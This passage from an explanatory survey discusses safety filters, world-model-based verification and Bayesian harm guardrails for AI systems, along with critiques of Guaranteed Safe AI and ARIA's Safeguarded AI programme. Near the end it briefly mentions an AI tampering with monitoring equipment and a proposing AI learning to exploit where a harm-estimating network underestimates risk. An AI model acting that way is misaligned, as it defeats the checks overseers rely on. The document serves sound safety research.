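A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the whole of B to stop its two unsafe actions, and the whole of C to stop its eight. It thereby refuses 50 of the 100 safe actions. It can't refuse fewer without accepting an unsafe action, and it needn't refuse more, because cell A contains none. The overlap of 50% is therefore the lowest possible refusal rate for such a filter. The same argument works for any number of cells. If cell *j* contains *s*ⱼ safe actions and *h*ⱼ unsafe ones, the overlap is

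$$\frac{\sum_{j:\,h_j\ge 1}s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

A better encoder might sort the same 110 actions into three cells: one with 80 safe actions and no unsafe ones, one with 15 safe and 3 unsafe, and one with 5 safe and 7 unsafe. The overlap would then be 20%.

The minimum applies only if the filter must stop every recorded unsafe action. If the engineer could tolerate two unsafe actions in the first example, the filter could accept cell B and refuse only 20% of the safe actions. The overlap also depends on cell size. If the cells were small enough to contain one action each, the overlap would be zero for every encoder, so it is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

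### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block, placed differently in each episode, appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and velocity. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

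Mootz and colleagues built safety filters on three different latents. The first is the planner's own latent, from a world model trained without safety labels. The second comes from a world model trained with the help of those labels. The third comes from a separate encoder trained on the labels, which leaves the world model unchanged. For each latent, they trained a classifier to predict whether an action is safe, and used a conformal threshold that should accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

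| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, if caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but nearly half of all episodes ended in a collision. With the separate encoder, about 7% did. The other two filters had lower collision rates, perhaps partly because they stopped the ball before it reached most of its goals.

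All three filters met the 2% target, but the filter using the planner's latent accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. Conformal prediction controls the average over all hazards, and most of the hazards involved walls, which a filter can avoid if it has the ball's position.

The clearest evidence comes from 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block, so that the same push is safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent refused the push in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. Moving its threshold would replace needless refusals with accepted unsafe pushes, or the reverse, but the filter would hardly ever be correct on both scenes in a pair. The filter on the separate latent was correct on both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

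Lost information doesn't explain every refusal. Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on the full state, including the block's position, and it still refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% level. A classifier can fail to use information in its input, so the separate encoder may do better partly because its latent is easier to learn from. Conversely, a classifier can make different decisions within a cell, which is how the filters on the first two latents refused only about 30% of safe actions despite overlaps above 90%. Mootz and colleagues tested one maze and one type of world model, and calibrated the filters on random actions instead of the planner's actions.

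### When the camera doesn't show the hazard

A separate encoder can recover what the world model discards, but only if the sensors recorded it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a test in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. When an infrared camera was added, it succeeded in every trial.

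They also trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at much more variable temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera. The model seems to have learned from the extra training that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the filter still couldn't determine when to lift it.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and had to avoid spilling. Kim and colleagues set a conformal threshold for a filter that used only the camera and for one that also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Each filter then allowed 14% of the pours from a full bottle. From an empty bottle, where every pour is safe, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

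## Guarantees for general AI systems relative to a world model

The filter for the rice bottle had to prevent only one kind of harm, but an AI system that writes software, advises patients or helps to run a power grid can cause many kinds, most of which involve people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving such systems the same kind of guarantee as the quadrotor's, a proof that holds relative to a model.

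### Model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and the safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model, and produces either a proof that it does or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The AI itself can stay a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

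Formally, the world model *m* gives, for each state *s* and action *a*, a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state:

$$m(s,a)\subseteq\Delta(O\times S)$$

*O* contains the possible observations, *S* the possible states, and Δ stands for all probability distributions over observation-state pairs. If the model's set contains a single distribution, the model assigns exact probabilities. If it contains several, the model doesn't specify how likely each distribution is to be the right one (economists call this Knightian uncertainty), and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. The set therefore serves as the model-error bound. The quadrotor's bound of 1 m/s², for example, corresponds to a set that allows every next state an error of that size could produce.

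Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, "if feasible", to overapproximate them. An overapproximation is a valid bound in the terms used so far, because it includes everything that could happen, along with some things that couldn't. Since this is required only "if feasible", a system can satisfy the definition with a set that leaves out something that could happen. Its proof then has the same gap as a proof that assumes a false disturbance bound.

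They also suggest a way to adjust a guarantee for possible errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that makes one decision a minute, 99% confidence over a year requires an ε of about one in 52 million. It would take some 300 years of operation without a model error to support a figure that small. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying a system for a short period and verifying it again before the next one. That makes each proof easier, but the risk still accumulates over the year.

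### When the disturbance is a person

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check the specification against all of them. A single system could then combine a strict model of its sensors with a much looser one of the people around it.

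An invented example shows how such a set can restrict a system. Suppose an AI system decides how much of a bank's deposits to lend, and the specification requires enough cash for five days of withdrawals. If customers withdraw at most 2% of the remaining deposits each day, the bank must keep 9.6% in cash. If they may withdraw 20% a day, it must keep 67%. Physics and weather records can justify a limit on wind speed, but no law of nature prevents every customer from withdrawing all their money on the same day. The only bound certain to hold is therefore 100%, which would prevent the bank from lending at all.

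The size of the withdrawals also depends on what the system does. Customers who learn that it has cut the cash reserve may withdraw faster, so the set has to vary with the action, and someone has to judge how people will react to a policy they have never seen. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a milder case, in which human drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and advise designers to assume that conditions will shift.

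A perfect model of physics wouldn't settle questions such as whether a molecule is toxic to humans. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, the answer depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

### Keeping the true theory on the list

If nobody can write down the right set of possibilities, it may be possible to select it using data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of theories of the world that are equally compatible with the evidence. One of them is correct, but we don't know which. A majority vote among the theories could miss a danger that only the correct one predicts, but the highest estimate of harm in the set can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate. In practice, some theories are far less plausible than others, so the method needs a rule for discarding theories that rarely discards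 the correct one.

The rule relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, new data do not on average raise the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability.

Suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory gives heads a 90% chance, and the true and rival theories each have a prior probability of 50%. The reciprocal of the true theory's probability starts at 2. After a head, the true theory's posterior falls to 36% and the reciprocal rises to 2.8. After a tail, the posterior rises to 83% and the reciprocal falls to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected reciprocal after one toss is still 2.

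By Ville's inequality, the number therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, as with the gambler's money in the test of robustness margins. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however much data comes in. This holds even if the data are not independent or depend on the AI's own actions.

Bengio and colleagues then rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep the theory in place *n* if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for the first *n* theories:

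$$\mathcal I_\alpha=\Big\{\,i_n:\;P(i_n\mid D)\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(i_m\mid D)\Big\}$$

*D* is the data so far, and the threshold α decides how many theories count as plausible. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this set at all times, and for every action under consideration

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{i\in\mathcal I_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

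A guardrail built on this bound rejects any action for which the right-hand side exceeds a chosen limit.

### Three theories about a power line

Suppose an AI system proposes to switch off a power line for repairs, and three theories, equally likely at the start, predict how the rest of the grid will respond.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the total down to its rank | Predicted chance of a blackout |
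|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 15% | 15.8% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 60% |

The threshold determines the bound. Each theory had a prior of one third, so the set keeps the true theory with probability at least 1 − 3α.

| Threshold α | Theories kept | Bound on the chance of a blackout | Guaranteed chance of keeping the true theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 1% | 40% |
| 0.1 | A and B | 5% | 70% |
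| 0.03 | A, B and C | 60% | 91% |

If the operator accepts a risk of up to 10%, the guardrail allows the repair at the first two thresholds and refuses it at the third. The refusal is unnecessary if A or B is true. If C is true, the guardrail allows an action with a 60% chance of causing a blackout at the first two thresholds. The average of the three predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is 4.6%, so a guardrail that used the average would also allow the repair.

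More data can relax the bound without a change in α. If C's posterior drops below 3%, the bound at the lowest threshold falls from 60% to 5%. But C's posterior will fall only if its predictions differ from the other theories' in situations the system has already encountered. If the theories disagree only about what happens when this line is off, the data will not change C's posterior.

Bengio and colleagues use this feature to deal with tampering. One theory may define harm as real damage and another as damage that the monitoring equipment records. No observation distinguishes the two theories while the equipment works. With a low enough α, both are likely to remain in the set, so a system that treats tampering as harmful under the first theory has reason to avoid it before any tampering has happened.

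### The exploding bandit

The guardrail was tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, known as a bandit. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a one, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit of about 4, which is what the best arm would pay on average across many games. Arms with higher average rewards are therefore more likely to cause an explosion. An arm that averages 4 does so on nearly half of all pulls, and one that averages 2 on about 2%.

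Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls each. They compared their guardrail with one that averaged the harm estimates over the posterior and one that was given the hidden list. Each guardrail rejected arms whose estimated chance of exploding on the next pull exceeded a limit.

Even with the guardrail that used the true world model, many games ended in an explosion when the risk limit was 10% per pull. If every pull carried exactly that risk, 93% of full-length games would end in an explosion. Under strict limits, this guardrail allowed almost no explosions. The averaging guardrail allowed none under strict limits but many under looser ones, where it also generally earned less than the guardrail that used the true model.

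The results for the Bayesian bound depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few arms, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected nearly all of them, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than simple averaging.

The theorem is informative only for the smallest, most cautious values of α in that range. The hidden list has 1,024 equally likely values, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a test without a guardrail, the bound held at larger values of α far more often than the theorem required, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, large values of α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

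### If the true theory is missing

In the bandit example, the hidden list was one of the 1,024 candidates by construction. For a general AI system, the assumption that the true theory is among the candidates plays the same role as a valid error bound. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what happens when that assumption is false.

Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and heads stands for harm, but the list contains only two theories, one giving heads a 60% chance and the other 40%. Each toss shifts the odds between them by a factor of 1.5, so the odds move at random and never settle. About 18% of runs of 100 tosses end with tails ahead by ten or more, and the posterior of the 40% theory is then at least 98%. With α at 0.05, the set keeps only that theory. The guardrail then reports a risk of at most 40% when the real risk is 50%, and the high posterior gives no sign that both theories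 are wrong.

A lower threshold would keep both theories and raise the bound to 60%. That bound is valid, but only because one of the two false theories happens to overestimate the risk. If their estimates had been 30% and 40% instead, no value of α would have given a valid bound.

A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it spreads the prior more thinly. With a million equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs an α below one in 20 million, and the guardrail then has to account for almost every pessimistic theory that the data haven't made very improbable. This is the same tradeoff as between wide and narrow bounds. An engineer also can't calculate how low α must be without knowing the prior of the true theory, much as SafeOpt's user needed a norm that nobody could supply.

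### Does an adequate world model exist?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that for the threats people worry about most, no adequate world model exists or is likely to exist soon. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, so they can cover the physical world only through a model of it. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers formally checked that the onboard software contained no internal faults of certain kinds, but this proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, flawless software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

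Biology is much harder to model. Dickson considers the proposal to require proof that a DNA synthesizer's products are harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, whereas a human body has some 36 trillion cells and a virus may act on it for years. Proving that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone would require a model of anyone who might read it. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

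Software can pose the same problem, even though every bit of it is knowable in principle. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* considers a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Proving that a program behaves as intended is feasible, but proving that it damages nothing elsewhere would require a description of everything it might affect.

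Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on analysing the threats directly. The concern is reasonable because people can trust a proof more than its model justifies. A team with a certificate may drop the tests and human checks that would have exposed an effect missing from the model.

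Another objection would apply even if the world model were perfect. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses classical results in computability to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe or whether it will stay safe after its next self-modification. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, had already answered the first part in the comments on Dickson's essay, arguing that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary programs. Checking each output also avoids having to predict the whole program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such containment is possible but says it sacrifices generality, speed or exactness. None of this answers Dickson's question, because checking outputs still requires predicting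 what they will do.

### Narrower claims, wider sets and monitors

The proponents' best reply to Dickson is to make a narrower claim. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that it demands a simulation of the human body, when Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Dickson's criticism does seem irrelevant to those synthesizers, which need only a list and a checked comparison, not a model of disease. But it seems correct for the "bioengineering agent" that Dalrymple and colleagues also describe, which uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a bound.

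Nora Ammann, another co-author, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be sound without being exact or having complete data about the starting conditions. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. She also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a verifier can prove that a probability is at most 1%.

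This addresses the complaint that models are imprecise, but not that they omit things. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A set that allows people to do anything is sound, but as in the bank example, it may leave the AI nothing useful to do. The hard part is excluding some behaviours without excluding any that could occur. Ammann's example of a good abstraction comes from a table-tennis robot, whose designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to win matches against some human players, but she acknowledges that it had no certified error bound.

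Her further defence is a runtime monitor that can call on a cautious backup. With a suitable backup, the verifier only has to show that the system can still recover over the next couple of steps. Monitoring is useful even with a conditional guarantee, because the monitor should check the guarantee's premises. One critic, commenting on the same post, unfairly calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless "if you believed that we had a guarantee". A better reason for doubt is that runtime checks can come too late to undo harm. For example, a monitor can't retract a published recipe for a toxin.

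Dalrymple and colleagues make two more arguments. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others inspect them. This is a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't make any particular model adequate. The second is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, someone can model its world well enough. But a planner needs to understand only the part of the world involved in its plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong under every action the verifier permits, including accidents.

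### The work in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple designed the programme to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

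The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the skills the workflow needed, so paying a dedicated team to train specialized systems no longer seemed worthwhile. The programme would instead broaden its tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

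Ammann has since taken over as director. Her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), confirms that £18 million moved from training AI to building tools. It also acknowledges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme's new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

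ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI and to politics, not to the critics. Even so, the programme has moved towards the area where Dickson thought formal methods would succeed. For many properties of a program, the code itself supplies most of the model, so there is much less to leave out. The larger ambition remains in the tools, which should represent uncertainty both with and without probabilities, and in possible later uses such as balancing an energy grid or managing supply chains. Those uses would again require bounds on what people do.

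Research on learned models has moved towards measuring their errors during use. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that an agent continually estimate how far its model can be trusted in each region and pass these estimates to the verifier. In one example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The proposal is still a research agenda, and Delgrange says that existing techniques depend on assumptions that fail in open-ended settings.

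The Bayesian approach is at a similar stage. The revised version of Bengio and colleagues' paper, which cites work from 2025, still lists as open problems how to compute the posteriors, how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly, and how to limit needless caution. They hope that partial theories, such as the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, could remove the need for one theory that is right about everything. They also plan to estimate the bound with a neural network, but the AI that proposes actions might learn to find cases where the network underestimates the harm.
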